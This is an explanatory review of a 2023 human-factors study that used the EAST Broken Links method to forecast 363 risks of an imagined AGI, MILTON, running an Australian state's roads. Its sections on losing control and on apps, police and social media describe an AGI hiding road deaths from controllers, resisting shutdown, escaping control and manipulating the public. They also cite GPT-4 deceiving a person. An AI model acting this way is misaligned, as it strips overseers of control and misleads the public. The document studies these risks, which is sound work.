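# Tony Carden and the EAST Broken Links forecast of risks from an AGI-run road system

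## The study, Tony Carden's part in it, and the gap it tried to fill

*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) examines what could go wrong if an artificial general intelligence managed the roads of one Australian state. No such system existed, so the eight researchers invented one, named it MILTON, and modelled the tasks, people, organisations and machines around it. Using the EAST Broken Links method, they then removed flows of information from the model one at a time and recorded what harm might follow. They identified 363 risks, ranging from poor road safety caused by missing crash data to an AGI escaping human control. The paper is in the 2023 volume of *Ergonomics* and was published online on 2 January 2024. The risks are specialists' judgements about a hypothetical system, and the paper gives no probability for any of them.

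In the study, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level, in contrast to narrow AI, which does one task or a few. The researchers work in human factors and ergonomics (HFE), which studies and designs how people, technology and organisations work together. An HFE specialist might lay out a control room, measure a pilot's workload or trace the causes of a rail accident.

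Much of this work concerns sociotechnical systems, in which people, organisations and machines together produce an outcome none could produce alone. A road network is one, since drivers, cars, traffic lights, police, insurers and road agencies all affect whether people get home safely. An emergent risk arises from interactions between the parts of a system, not from one faulty part. Suppose a crash closes a main road, and navigation apps send every driver down the quickest side street, which runs past a primary school as the children come out. The apps work, the drivers obey the law and the school closes on time, but the children are in more danger than the day before. An engineer who inspected each part separately would find nothing to repair. McLean and colleagues make much the same criticism of failure mode and effects analysis, an established engineering technique that examines components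 and their possible failures in isolation.

### Carden's part

Tony Carden is the fourth of the paper's eight authors, and the paper lists him at the Centre for Human Factors and Sociotechnical Systems at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland. He has also worked as a principal ergonomist at WorkSafe Victoria, the state's workplace safety regulator. *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023), a related conference paper on an AGI combat aircraft, lists WorkSafe Victoria as his employer. He completed a doctorate on the design of regulation in 2019.

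McLean and colleagues give initials for most of the work, so Carden's share is fairly easy to trace. He was one of six authors who built the model's networks during a two-day workshop, and the same six went over the networks again after the other two, Neville Stanton and Chris Baber, had commented. Four of the six then combined the networks into tables, and the other four authors (Carden, Jason Thompson, Stanton and Baber) reviewed them. Scott McLean alone carried out the step that produced the risks, Paul Salmon checked it, and the remaining authors reviewed the result. Carden had also co-authored an earlier model of who controls what in Australian road transport, which the six used as source material.

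Carden helped build the model and check its results. The forecast is the group's work, and McLean's more than anyone else's.

### The case for acting early

By then Carden had been arguing for this kind of research for almost five years, nearly always with co-authors. Salmon, Hancock and Carden (2019) wrote *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence* for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. They argued that an AGI could do great damage without being hostile. It might find efficient ways to reach its goal that its designers had never considered, or develop goals of its own. They imagined an AGI assigned to prevent HIV that kills everyone who carries the virus, and a military drone that wipes out a whole community to be sure of hitting one target.

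One could object that a machine clever enough to carry out such a plan would know that nobody wanted it. But knowing what people want and acting on it are separate things, and the authors' argument about controls depends on the difference. Much of what keeps human beings in check, they pointed out, works through consciousness, emotion and moral values. An AGI could cause harm without having any of these, so the usual restraints might get no grip on it. They called for immediate work on three sets of controls:

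1. controls on designers and developers, so that they build safe systems;
2. controls inside the AGI, such as common sense, morals, operating procedures and decision rules;
3. controls in the wider system where the AGI will operate, such as regulation, codes of practice, monitoring and infrastructure.

HFE has most to add to the third set, because that set concerns everything around the machine. Salmon and colleagues also outlined a process in which researchers would model a system's existing controls, model how an AGI would probably behave within them, look for risks, design new controls for any they found, and then model the system again to see whether the risks had gone. The road study covers roughly the first half of that process. It suggests some remedies but leaves the development of controls, and any second round of modelling, to later research.

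The 2019 article is less convincing on timing. It treats the eventual arrival of AGI as almost certain, gives a range from 2029 to the end of the century, and calls the next decade or so critical. A range that wide cannot show that any particular decade is critical. The better argument for starting early is that controls take years to design and test, which is true whenever AGI arrives.

*The ghost of Christmas yet to come* (Thompson, Salmon and colleagues, 2020), another article for The Conversation, is a lighter version, with Carden as the fifth of five authors. It replaces Santa Claus with "SantaNet", an AGI that must deliver presents to all the world's deserving children in one night. SantaNet sets up covert surveillance to find out who has been good, and it may use up the earth's resources on toys. It can also reduce its workload by raising the standard for good behaviour or giving children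 reasons to misbehave. This last example is the most instructive, because SantaNet would meet its goal exactly as stated but defeat its purpose. The article ends with the same three kinds of control.

UniSC's web page *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* describes a three-year project to design and test those three kinds of controls. The Australian Research Council funded both this project and the road study. In *Artificial General intelligence*, an interview on the Sydney radio station 2SER, the presenters asked Carden how advanced this new form of AI is and what happens if it goes wrong.

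Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2019) made a narrower case, about methods, to their own profession when they presented *Humanising non-human systems* to Australian ergonomists in Canberra that November. In a journal paper that followed, *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) took a fictional AGI, physicist Max Tegmark's "Prometheus", and considered what each of fifteen categories of HFE method could contribute to its design. They found a use for all fifteen, though some methods would need extending. This is weak evidence, because the three HFE researchers were assessing their own discipline's methods, and finding a use for every category gives a developer little help in choosing which to use first.

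Carden's individual views are easiest to see in Salmon, Baber and colleagues (2023), *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence*, in which ten researchers each answered three questions: what the main risks are, which HFE concepts matter, and how HFE can help. Carden began by writing that efforts to control AI risk sat mainly within computer science and were led by developers who stood to profit from AI. He expected AGI to pose catastrophic risks, either because its values diverge from human ones or because people use it maliciously. He also expected it to share the problems of narrow AI, such as biased training data, lost jobs and wealth concentrated among its owners. He added the hazards of the early stages of AGI development, which he thought others had neglected.

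That third category follows from his view of how AGI will come about. Carden expected AI to move gradually from narrow to general, becoming competent at one function at a time. Each new function would interact with the people and organisations around it and with whatever earlier functions had already changed, so someone would have to reassess the risks at each step. He called value alignment (making an AI's goals match human ones) and legal limits on owners essential but insufficient. He also wanted HFE principles in the foundations of both the AGI and the system around it, and many disciplines involved. He thought eliminating the risks seemed impossible given the money and motivation behind AGI, which left mitigation. The methods he recommended did not include EAST Broken Links, but McLean and Salmon did name it. McLean's example of an AGI with conflicting goals was one that manages a road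 system.

Salmon and colleagues report broad agreement among the ten that AGI could pose an existential threat, but individual answers varied. Nancy Cooke, who studies teamwork between people and machines, rejected the idea that AGI is possible. Missy Cummings, a professor of robotics, was far more worried about people who already treated narrow systems as if they were general.

### What the 2021 review found missing

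The road study's claim to novelty rests on an earlier literature review, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021). Carden is not among its six authors. They followed PRISMA, a standard set of guidelines for systematic reviews, and on 26 August 2020 they searched three academic databases for English-language journal articles on the risks of AI at or above human level. The search returned 136 records, 39 of them duplicates. They excluded 80 more based on titles and abstracts, then read the remaining 17 in full and kept 11. They added five articles from the bibliographies, for a total of 16.

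Eight of the sixteen articles were philosophical discussions, five used modelling, two assessed existing risk standards and legal institutions, and one surveyed public perceptions. The models mostly dealt with whether and how a dangerous AGI might come into being. Barrett and Baum used fault trees, which are diagrams that work back from a catastrophe to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Naudé and Dimitri modelled the race to build AGI as a contest in which all entrants must invest but only the winner receives a prize.

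Only three articles gave any specifics about what the AGI would do, and even those were broad. One covered twelve occupations, along with driverless cars and smart homes; another dealt with a malicious AI. McLean and colleagues considered this a serious limitation because analysts cannot begin to apply most formal risk assessment methods without a description of the system's tasks and goals. The newest methods also require a description of its surroundings.

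The reviewers sorted the risks they found into six categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AGI removing itself from human control | Failures to contain or confine an AGI during development, and loss of control afterwards |
| Unsafe goals | Goals that people set badly, or that the AGI makes unsafe as it improves itself |
| Development of unsafe AGI | Poor-quality systems and political tension from a race to be first |
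| Poor ethics, morals and values | An AGI with the wrong morals, or with no capacity for moral judgement |
| Inadequate management | Risk management and law that cannot cope with AGI |
| Existential risks | Dangers to humanity as a whole, including mass suffering |

The six categories overlap, because the last describes an outcome and the other five are mostly ways of reaching it. Even so, they are used outside ergonomics. MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) presents them as one of the frameworks in a public catalogue of AI risks. The categories leave out ordinary operational problems, such as an AGI with sound goals never receiving the crash reports it needs, and most of the 363 risks are of this kind.

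The size of the gap is harder to judge, because the reviewers excluded books, conference proceedings and preprints, while acknowledging that computer scientists routinely publish new research at conferences. Their search terms included "strong AI" and "technological singularity" but not "AI alignment", the phrase under which much of the technical work appears. The review is good evidence that journals held few formal studies of AGI risk by mid-2020, but it doesn't show that nobody had done such work. The 2023 paper also states the finding more strongly than the review does. McLean and colleagues write in their discussion that earlier research had not included specific AGI functions, specific domains or formal risk modelling in advance, whereas the review had found a few articles with each.

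The narrower claim, that none of the sixteen articles examined one AGI in one job and traced its connections to the people and machines around it, still holds. The team chose roads partly because road authorities have been slow to respond to the risks of new technology, such as mobile phones. They also expected governments to adopt AGI quickly on the roads, where 1.35 million people die each year worldwide. But they had to invent the detail that the literature lacked, so each of the 363 risks depends on their description of a machine nobody had built.

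## How the risks were derived from three networks

The method that turned this description into a list of risks comes from a study of a Royal Navy training exercise, Stanton and Harvey's *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems* (2017). Analysts usually looked for risks in large systems by checking each task against a catalogue of human errors. Stanton and Harvey objected that this directed attention to individual tasks and technologies and away from the system as a whole. They proposed treating an accident as information that failed to reach the person, machine or task that needed it.

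They gave three transport disasters as examples. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left harbour with its bow doors open and capsized, because nobody had told the crew on the bridge that the doors were open. In the Kegworth air crash of 1989, the pilots shut down the wrong engine because the aircraft's instruments had not made clear which one was on fire. At Ladbroke Grove in 1999, a train driver sped up as he passed a red signal and hit an express, because the signals had not made clear to him that the line ahead was closed. A light on the bridge that shows whether the doors are open will help every crew that sails. Telling crews to be more careful achieves little, even though an investigator could call all three disasters human error.

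Stanton and Harvey claimed that "most, if not all, accidents and near misses" result at least partly from failures of this kind. This is hard to disprove, because almost any accident fits the description. When a worn tyre bursts, for instance, the driver lacked information about the tyre. The claim also fits poorly when the recipient gets the information but ignores it, as an AGI might do with what it knows about people's wishes. Neville Stanton, who is also one of the road study's eight authors, has since widened the claim slightly in a set of lecture slides, *Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)*. He added communicating wrong information as a cause of accidents, but listed it among possible future developments of the method. The road study deals only with information that goes missing.

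### A jet that imitates a missile

Before breaking any links, an analyst uses EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork) to model the system as three networks. The task network shows the activities and how they depend on each other. The social network shows the agents (people, organisations and machines) and who passes information to whom. The information network shows the pieces of information in use and how they relate.

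In some earlier work, researchers built these networks from observation. Stanton used a timed transcript of who spoke to whom in the control room to study a submarine returning to periscope depth. Stanton and Harvey had no recording of the navy exercise. They interviewed one expert, a Royal Air Force wing commander, who also commented on the networks as they drew them, and they added details from official documents.

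In the exercise, a Hawk jet simulates a sea-skimming missile by flying low over the sea towards a frigate, so that the ship's gunners and radar operators can practise defending against one. The Hawk has no radar altimeter to measure its height above the water precisely, so the pilot judges height by eye from the waves. After a Hawk hit the sea in 2000, without loss of life, the Navy raised the minimum height. It raised it again after the Harrier retired in 2010 and pilots with less experience of this kind of flying moved to the Hawk.

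Stanton and Harvey's model had seven agents with 19 links between them, ten tasks with 12 links, and 25 pieces of information. One of the agents was the sea, which gives the pilot cues but receives nothing. Stanton and Harvey broke each of the 31 social and task links and, for every piece of information the link should have carried, wrote down what could go wrong. This produced 137 risks, an average of between four and five per link. They left the information network intact because they reasoned that information fails only when an agent or a task fails to pass it on or use it.

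One row of their table concerns the link from the pilot to the duty holder, the person accountable for the risk to life. If information about a near miss isn't passed on, the risk is that the duty holder never learns of incidents during Hawk flights. The mitigation is that pilots must clearly report all relevant incidents. The wing commander confirmed that pilots vary in what they report because they differ on what counts as a risk or a near miss. Stanton and Harvey took this as some support for their approach. However, the mitigation does little more than restate the risk as an instruction, and a pilot who doesn't think of something as a near miss won't report it even if the rule is firm.

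Other rows show a conflict over flying height. In some, the risk assessment is meant to inform revisions of the safe flying height, which protects the pilot. Another covers the link between flying the jet as a missile and training the Navy. The missing item there is altitude, because a jet that flies too high simulates a missile poorly for the crew. Raising the minimum height therefore reduced the pilot's risk and increased the crew's. To illustrate the danger to the crew, Stanton's slides include the example of HMS *Sheffield*, which an Exocet missile struck in May 1982 after the crew detected it too late to react. Twenty of the crew died, and a later report severely criticised training and procedures.

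Stanton and Harvey count this shift of risk from pilot to crew among the study's discoveries. But in their background account of the Hawk, which draws on the interviews, they already note that a higher minimum height could make the training worse. The table set out both sides of the conflict clearly in one place, but the wing commander probably knew about it before any links were broken.

In *Using the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) broken-links approach*, Lane, Salmon and Cherney applied the same procedure to a darknet market, an online marketplace that mostly sells illegal goods. Broken links were desirable in this case, so they looked for where disruption would harm the market most. They found weak points in registration, deposits, listing details and the messages used to settle disputes.

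### Inventing the road system

The Hawk and the darknet market existed, so researchers could check a model against facts. But McLean and colleagues had to construct an envisioned world, a detailed description, made for analysis, of a system that does not yet exist.

In that world, the government of one Australian state owns MILTON, the Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network, and brings it into service around 2050. The researchers chose the date to agree with forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Fully autonomous cars share the roads with semi-autonomous cars and with cars that people drive themselves, since the researchers assumed that the older vehicles would not have disappeared by then. MILTON has four goals:

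- safety, meaning fewer crashes, injuries and deaths;
- efficiency, meaning less congestion, shorter journeys and better movement of freight;
- the environment, meaning lower emissions and less pollution;
- the economy, meaning a cheaper transport system that supports growth.

MILTON controls the autonomous vehicles, intelligent road infrastructure, electronic signs and surveillance systems, among other things. It communicates with road users, police, emergency services and governments through apps, radio, news and social media, and direct connections to vehicles and roadside equipment. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors MILTON.

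The researchers worked out these details in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which current road transport functions an AGI could take over. In the other two, they built an abstraction hierarchy, a map with a system's purposes at the top and its physical parts at the bottom. The levels above an item show why it is there, while those below show how the system achieves it. A roadside camera, for example, would sit near the bottom, with detecting dangerous driving above it and safety at the top. The researchers set MILTON's goals first, then considered which people, machines and infrastructure it would need. They also considered privacy, human rights, fairness and whether the public would trust it.

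The forecast's main source on how Australian roads work was the control model that Carden had co-authored. *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system* (Read, McLean and colleagues, 2023) maps who sets rules for whom when new technology reaches those roads, and what feedback comes back. Read, McLean and colleagues drafted the map, and then ten outside specialists from government, universities and industry spent two hours looking for missing actors, controls and feedback, using highly automated vehicles and cameras that detect drivers on their phones as test cases. Nobody outside the research team reviewed MILTON, however, so the outside check covers the roads of the early 2020s and not those of 2050.

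During the workshops, the researchers also noted expected and unexpected consequences that MILTON might have, and they drew on these notes in the later risk assessment. Some of the 363 risks may therefore have occurred to them before they broke any links, much as the conflict over the Hawk's height was already in the case history. This makes it harder to tell how many risks the method itself uncovered, though it doesn't make the earlier ones less plausible.

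### Breaking the links

After defining the envisioned world, the team drew the task, social and information networks and combined them into two tables of the information that should pass between each pair of tasks and each pair of agents. McLean then broke the links and recorded what could follow from the loss of each item. Salmon checked the results, and the two settled any disagreements by discussion. B. J. King, another author, sorted the risks into categories, and McLean reviewed the sorting.

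The task network has five nodes: operating the road system, operating the AGI, monitoring the road system, managing the AGI and managing public relations. The team grouped 37 smaller tasks into these five to keep the analysis manageable. Humans monitor only the management of the AGI. The team linked two tasks if they happened together, or if one followed the other, depended on it or was affected by its outcome. The social network has 33 agents, including MILTON, cyclists, insurers, cameras and the state government. The information network has 41 items, from crash data and complaints to MILTON's plans and "imagination" (its simulations of possible courses of action).

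One of the 41 items is traffic status. It should pass along the social network's link from MILTON to the drivers of semi-autonomous cars, who need it to choose a route. McLean supposed that it did not pass. The drivers would then plan their trips without knowing about the traffic, making their journeys and the road system inefficient, which is a risk to efficiency. Information about road conditions should pass along the same link, and travel would be unsafe if the drivers did not receive it, which is a separate risk to safety.

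Traffic status also travels along other links, and each can produce another risk. If connected autonomous vehicles fail to send it to MILTON, MILTON cannot plan routes or manage traffic efficiently. If traffic status fails to pass from operating the road system to operating the AGI, congestion results. The total of 363 therefore counts missing items at particular links, and many entries describe much the same problem caused by failures at different links.

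The entry for semi-autonomous cars also assumes that the drivers have no other way to find out. They might hear about a jam on the radio or see it on an app, and the social network includes both the media and personal apps. An analysis that followed those other routes might find that some broken links would do little harm. The paper's examples go straight from the missing item to the bad outcome, without indicating how long the failure lasts or how likely it is.

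King could place one risk in several categories, so the category totals add up to more than 363. A failure that left MILTON without the status of connected vehicles, for instance, counted under both safety and efficiency. Risks that fitted none of the four goals went into new categories, such as MILTON escaping human control. King also recorded whether each risk would hinder improvements to MILTON, the road system or both. If complaints from the public never reached MILTON, for example, it would have less information to improve itself with.

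Stanton and Harvey's table gave a mitigation for each risk. The published extracts from the road study stop at the outcome.

### Measuring the networks

Before breaking the links, the team calculated how densely connected each network was. NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks, defines the density of a network with directed links as

*density = E / (n(n − 1))*

where *E* is the number of links and *n* the number of nodes. Each node can send a link to every node except itself, so *n*(*n* − 1) is the number of links possible. A density of 1 means that every possible link exists. The published figures roughly agree with the formula:

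| Network | Nodes | Possible links | Reported links | Calculated density | Reported density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5 | 20 | 15 | .750 | .75 |
| Agents | 33 | 1,056 | 546 | .517 | .51 |
| Information | 41 | 1,640 | 433 | .264 | .27 |

The paper's scores for individual nodes imply slightly different totals: 584 links between agents, for a density of .55, and 443 between pieces of information. A total of 443 gives a density of .27, so the reported total of 433 is probably a misprint.

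The high figure for tasks is due in large part to how the team drew the network. They grouped 37 tasks into five and allowed four different grounds for linking any two, so most of the five were likely to be linked.

The team also scored each node on four measures of centrality, or how connected and well placed it is:

- Out-degree centrality is the share of other nodes to which a node sends links.
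- In-degree centrality is the share of other nodes from which it receives them.
- Closeness centrality is higher the fewer steps a node needs to reach all the others.
- Betweenness centrality is higher the more often a node lies on the shortest path between two others.

A node counted as "key" on a measure if its score was at least one standard deviation above the network's mean. Stanton and Harvey had used much the same threshold with a single measure. The rule is relative, so almost any network will have some key nodes, however weakly connected it is. MILTON does not meet the threshold on any of the four measures, although personal apps, the police and social media qualify.

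That result is odd if the social network is what McLean and colleagues describe. They say it included only interactions between MILTON and other agents, and they list the omission of other interactions as a limitation of the study. In such a network, MILTON would be at the centre because every link would involve it. There could be at most 64 links, one in each direction between MILTON and each of the 32 other agents, but they report 546. By their scores, MILTON has 31 links (19 outgoing and 12 incoming), whereas personal apps have 57.

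The most likely explanation is that the team drew the whole network and McLean broke only MILTON's links, though the paper doesn't confirm this. The number of risks supports this explanation. The social network produced 222 risks, about seven for each of MILTON's 31 links. If McLean had broken all 546 links, well over half would have produced no risk. MILTON is also at one end of the link in every example the paper gives of a broken social link.

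On this reading, the density and centrality scores describe the whole network, but the social risks come from only about one link in eighteen. The list would leave out a failure between the police and drivers, or between a navigation app and its users. McLean and colleagues accept that omitting such interactions kept them from finding further emergent risks, and they call their list a subset of the possible risks.

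## The 363 risks and what the authors concluded from them

Broken task links produced 141 of the 363 risks, and broken social links produced the other 222. McLean and colleagues sorted the risks under MILTON's four goals and five further categories.

| Category | Task links | Social links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
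| Design | none reported | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Removal from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation of MILTON | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Because the categories overlap, the totals add up to 488. McLean and colleagues define the four goals, but not design or compliance.

The researchers write that more than 80% of the risks concerned safety and efficiency. This is possible, but it can't be confirmed from their counts, because the 315 entries for safety and efficiency include a risk twice if it belongs to both. The share would be 87% (315 of 363) if no risk belonged to both, and about half if the two categories overlapped as much as possible. It exceeds 80% only if no more than 24 risks belong to both, which seems unlikely because the researchers say that risks commonly fell into several categories. They may have simply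 added the two counts and divided by 363.

The counts are also a poor guide to which risks matter most. Information sent along many links, such as road conditions, can produce many entries, while MILTON's plans need to reach only the few people who control it. Safety therefore has almost nine times as many entries as removal from human control, but safety failures aren't necessarily nine times as likely or as serious.

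### Missing data and lost chances to learn

The paper prints 30 of the 363 risks, and 24 of those are fairly mundane. In one, MILTON's crash and injury data don't reach vehicle manufacturers, who then don't improve how well their cars protect the people inside. In another, the same data don't reach the state government, so ministers miss new kinds of crash, such as collisions between connected autonomous vehicles, and road safety policy doesn't change. In a third, manufacturers never learn how much environmental damage their vehicles do, so they don't reduce emissions.

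Two of the economic rows show how much judgement went into the outcomes. When companies don't receive information about costs, the recorded result is overspending for public transport companies and underspending for freight companies. Either kind of company could make either mistake, but McLean recorded one plausible consequence for each.

None of these failures requires an AGI. An ordinary traffic computer or a government department that didn't send crash data to car makers would cause the same harm. This makes the rows more believable, since road agencies already know such problems. It also means that much of the list is about running a large, centralised road system, whether or not an AGI runs it.

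McLean and colleagues describe the effect on learning as a core finding. MILTON would improve by taking in information, acting on it and observing the results. Without detailed crash data, it would not learn that a new condition or interaction was causing crashes, so it would keep managing the roads as before. The researchers see a similar problem today, because police often record the information a court needs rather than the information that would help prevent another crash.

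King's coding of what each risk would hold back gave these totals:

| What would fail to improve | Task links | Social links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILTON only | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| The road system only | 23 | 163 | 186 |
| Both | 62 | 46 | 108 |

These figures add up to 362, so all but one of the 363 risks apparently received a learning code, which means the code cannot separate the risks that threaten learning from those that don't. McLean and colleagues concede that it may seem obvious that missing data would harm MILTON's performance, but they defend the finding by saying that earlier AGI research rarely examined a particular job in this detail.

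Of the 141 task risks, 118 would hold back MILTON, alone or together with the roads, while most of the social risks would hold back only the road system. This makes sense if many of the broken social links run from MILTON to companies, governments and drivers, who need its information to make their own improvements. Without that information, the organisations could learn nothing even while MILTON was learning well.

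Gaps in the data might also cause MILTON to make mistakes. The researchers expect an AGI with partial information to use abductive reasoning, which means choosing the explanation that best fits the available evidence. Suppose MILTON knew that crashes had increased at a junction but had no record of a broken streetlight there. It might blame speeding and lower the limit without fixing the light. A human engineer could make the same mistake, but MILTON could repeat it across a whole state.

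McLean and colleagues count it as a risk when MILTON lacks the information to improve itself, but elsewhere they list self-improvement among the steps by which an AGI might become too powerful to control. In his own written answers on AGI risk, Carden expected repeated self-improvement to magnify the most serious dangers. A broken link that slows MILTON's learning could therefore be a hazard or a safeguard, depending on what MILTON would learn, which the codes don't record.

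### The task of keeping the public on side

McLean and colleagues give public relations as their main example of a risk that earlier AGI research had missed. The public might not hear how MILTON was performing against its goals, or might not see what it cost. People would then lose trust in it, and the government might eventually remove it. To prevent this, the researchers want MILTON to respond to what people need and expect, and to give them accurate information.

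Carden's team built public relations into the model as one of its five tasks and linked it to all the others, which gave it high scores and many links to break. The 73 risks follow partly from that decision, although the team writes that public relations "emerged" as a critical task. The decision was still sensible, because an AGI could do little to manage the roads if drivers refused to obey it.

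MILTON's removal is less clearly a bad outcome. Removing it could lead to deaths if it were working well and the public had turned against it because of poor communication, but if it were working badly, removal would be the safeguard working as intended. A broken link between MILTON and the public is harmful because people can't tell whether MILTON is working well.

### Losing control of MILTON

Removal from human control accounts for 21 of the risks, under 6% of the total. The paper prints six of them:

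| Missing information | Should pass from | Should pass to | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Managing the AGI | Operating the AGI | MILTON may choose its own functions and escape control to pursue its own goals |
| Explanations | MILTON | Its controllers | They mistrust it and fail to use its best ideas; MILTON may begin to be dishonest |
| Behaviour | MILTON | Its controllers | They can't check it against rules and ethics, or control it |
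| Plans | MILTON | Its controllers | They don't know what it intends and lose some control |
| "Imagination" (simulated options) | MILTON | Its controllers | They mistrust it and can't stop plans that would harm road users |
| Awareness | MILTON | Its controllers | They don't know what it understands or how it reasons, and may lose control |

In the row on objectives, the goals that people set fail to reach MILTON, which is meant to carry them out. The recorded outcome depends on MILTON then adopting goals of its own, but it might equally do nothing or keep following its old instructions.

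McLean and colleagues base a longer argument on the other five rows, which concern what the controllers can see. MILTON might fail to report its plans or behaviour, either by accident or deliberately. It could hide unfavourable figures, such as rising deaths or emissions, to avoid being punished, for example by losing some of its functions or its autonomy. Its controllers would then be unable to supervise it properly, and it would be free to advance itself or pursue other goals.

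They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis to explain why a road manager would behave like this. The thesis holds that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include staying switched on, acquiring resources and becoming more intelligent. MILTON can't reduce crashes after someone has turned it off, so it would have a reason to prevent that even if it placed no value on its own survival. McLean and colleagues also cite an early report that GPT-4, a language model, had deceived a person to get past a security check.

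They write that any sufficiently intelligent agent *will* develop such aims, which is a stronger claim than Bostrom's that many are likely to. Even Bostrom's weaker version of the thesis is open to dispute. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine what an agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were picked at random. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's present desires. These results give the thesis some support, but they fall well short of showing that an agent would plan to deceive the road authority. Concealment is also risky, because a machine caught hiding deaths would probably be switched off sooner than one that reported them.

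The broken links provide no evidence of a motive. When McLean removed MILTON's plans from the link to its controllers, he could show that the controllers would not see those plans, but the result would be the same if the cause were a severed cable, a badly designed screen or a scheming machine. The motive comes from the AGI literature, which the team had put into the model from the start. The 2021 review by McLean and colleagues, one of the sources for the networks, had already listed AGI removing itself from human control, and two of the 41 items in the information network were "threats to AGI" and "threats from AGI". Because the danger was in the model before anyone broke a link, finding it again at the end does not independently confirm the literature.

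In the study's defence, its six rows on this danger name particular information, who should send it and who needs it. That gives a designer more to work with than an instruction to "keep the AGI under control", because each row can be checked. For example, a designer could check whether the controllers receive MILTON's plans before it acts on them, and whether they see the options it simulated and rejected or only the one it chose. These checks are worth making whether or not MILTON would ever have a reason to hide anything.

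The rows also differ in how easily MILTON could hide the information, though McLean and colleagues do not point this out. MILTON would find it hard to hide a rise in road deaths, because police, ambulance crews, insurers and bereaved families would know about them. But its plans and simulations might exist only inside MILTON, leaving the controllers with no other source for them. This makes the rows on plans, imagination and awareness the most worrying of the six.

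The network scores add to this concern. The AGI's controllers receive information from about nine of the other 32 agents, the fourth-lowest number in the social network. The people who maintain the AGI receive it from about five, while the police receive it from 28. If the real system looked like the model, the people responsible for MILTON would be among those least able to check its reports against other sources. Linking the controllers directly to the police and insurers could easily fix this.

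McLean and colleagues add that in the long term, as MILTON learned more, it would probably conclude that roads kill too many people, cost too much and damage the environment, and it might recommend abolishing the road system. This resembles the way SantaNet meets a goal while defeating its purpose. Abolishing the roads would end crashes and traffic emissions, but MILTON is also supposed to improve the movement of freight and support economic growth, so it would have to ignore those goals or find another way to move everything. MILTON would also be making the recommendation openly, and the government could refuse it.

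Conflict between MILTON's goals is a more likely source of trouble. With 37 smaller tasks, it would constantly have to decide which came first. The researchers suggest that it might drop some tasks, or merge several into combinations that made no sense to the people working with it. This could happen even if every link were intact and MILTON had no wish to escape. The researchers identified this risk through general reasoning about AGI, because a method that looks only for missing information would not find it.

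### Apps, police and social media

The social network's three key agents had these scores on the four measures of centrality:

| Agent | Out-degree | In-degree | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal apps | .84 | .93 | .84 | .054 |
| Police | .81 | .87 | .82 | .042 |
| Social media | .75 | .62 | .78 | .035 |
| Threshold for a key agent | .71 | .75 | .76 | .030 |

The researchers also found that MILTON would probably have no direct connection with cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians, so it would have to reach them through apps, social media, radio and other media.

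This led them to worry about manipulation. MILTON might decide that human drivers were the main obstacle to safer roads and use social media to turn the public against them. It might send owners of older cars messages about how dangerous those cars are. It could also lobby governments, encourage insurers to raise premiums, or make the roads so inconvenient for older cars that their owners gave up. None of these steps would require MILTON to escape anyone's control. Some might look like ordinary road safety policy, since road agencies already run campaigns to change how people drive. The difference would be whether the messages were true and whether an elected government had chosen the aim.

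MILTON's job would make such campaigns easier. In the model, MILTON manages public relations, and the researchers want it to do this well. The skill and channels it would use to win public acceptance are much of what it would need to mislead the public.

The scores support the worry about manipulation less than McLean and colleagues suggest. The police had the second-highest closeness score of the 33 agents, at .82, although McLean and colleagues write that social media, the media and personal apps scored highest. Social media and the media both scored .78. The police also scored higher than social media on the other three measures, but the argument about manipulation leaves them out. It should probably include them, because drivers can ignore a social media post more easily than a police car. MILTON could send the police selective data about older cars, and officers would then stop more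 of them.

A high score also shows only that an agent has many links or useful ones, not that people believe or act on what reaches them through those links. The researchers drew the links from their expectations of 2050. MILTON, for example, has no direct link to cyclists because the researchers didn't draw one. The scores therefore express their expectations in numbers.

The same caution applies to McLean and colleagues' comparison with Lane and colleagues' darknet market, because the two teams modelled different things and made their own decisions about what counted as a link. Lane and colleagues found densities of .20 to .26 in networks of 12 or 13 agents, at most about half the density of the much larger road network. Density usually falls as a network grows, so McLean and colleagues took the road network's higher density as a sign that the system was unusually well connected, which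 would help MILTON achieve its goals.

### What the authors recommend

To protect MILTON's ability to learn, McLean and colleagues call for complete, diverse, high-quality training data. This only partly addresses the problem they found. Training data shape an AI before it goes into service, but most of their risks involve information that fails to arrive while MILTON is running the roads. Their suggestion that AGI should be able to cope with missing or unexpected data fits these risks better. If crash reports stopped arriving, for example, a system that detected the gap could request them or act more cautiously until they resumed.

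They also recommend giving AGI common-sense knowledge, so that it can judge whether data are accurate, and having people check and correct its reasoning. Salmon, Hancock and Carden had already listed common sense as an internal control in 2019, before the analysis. For conflicts between goals, they propose setting minimum and maximum priorities or using rules for trade-offs. For example, MILTON might be allowed to shorten journeys only while the expected number of injuries stayed below a fixed limit, which people would have to choose.

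MILTON would need extensive surveillance to work, including of people's health and satisfaction as well as their driving. McLean and colleagues question how far society would accept this but leave the matter open. This question complicates their call for better data, because the links they want to keep intact also carry people's information.

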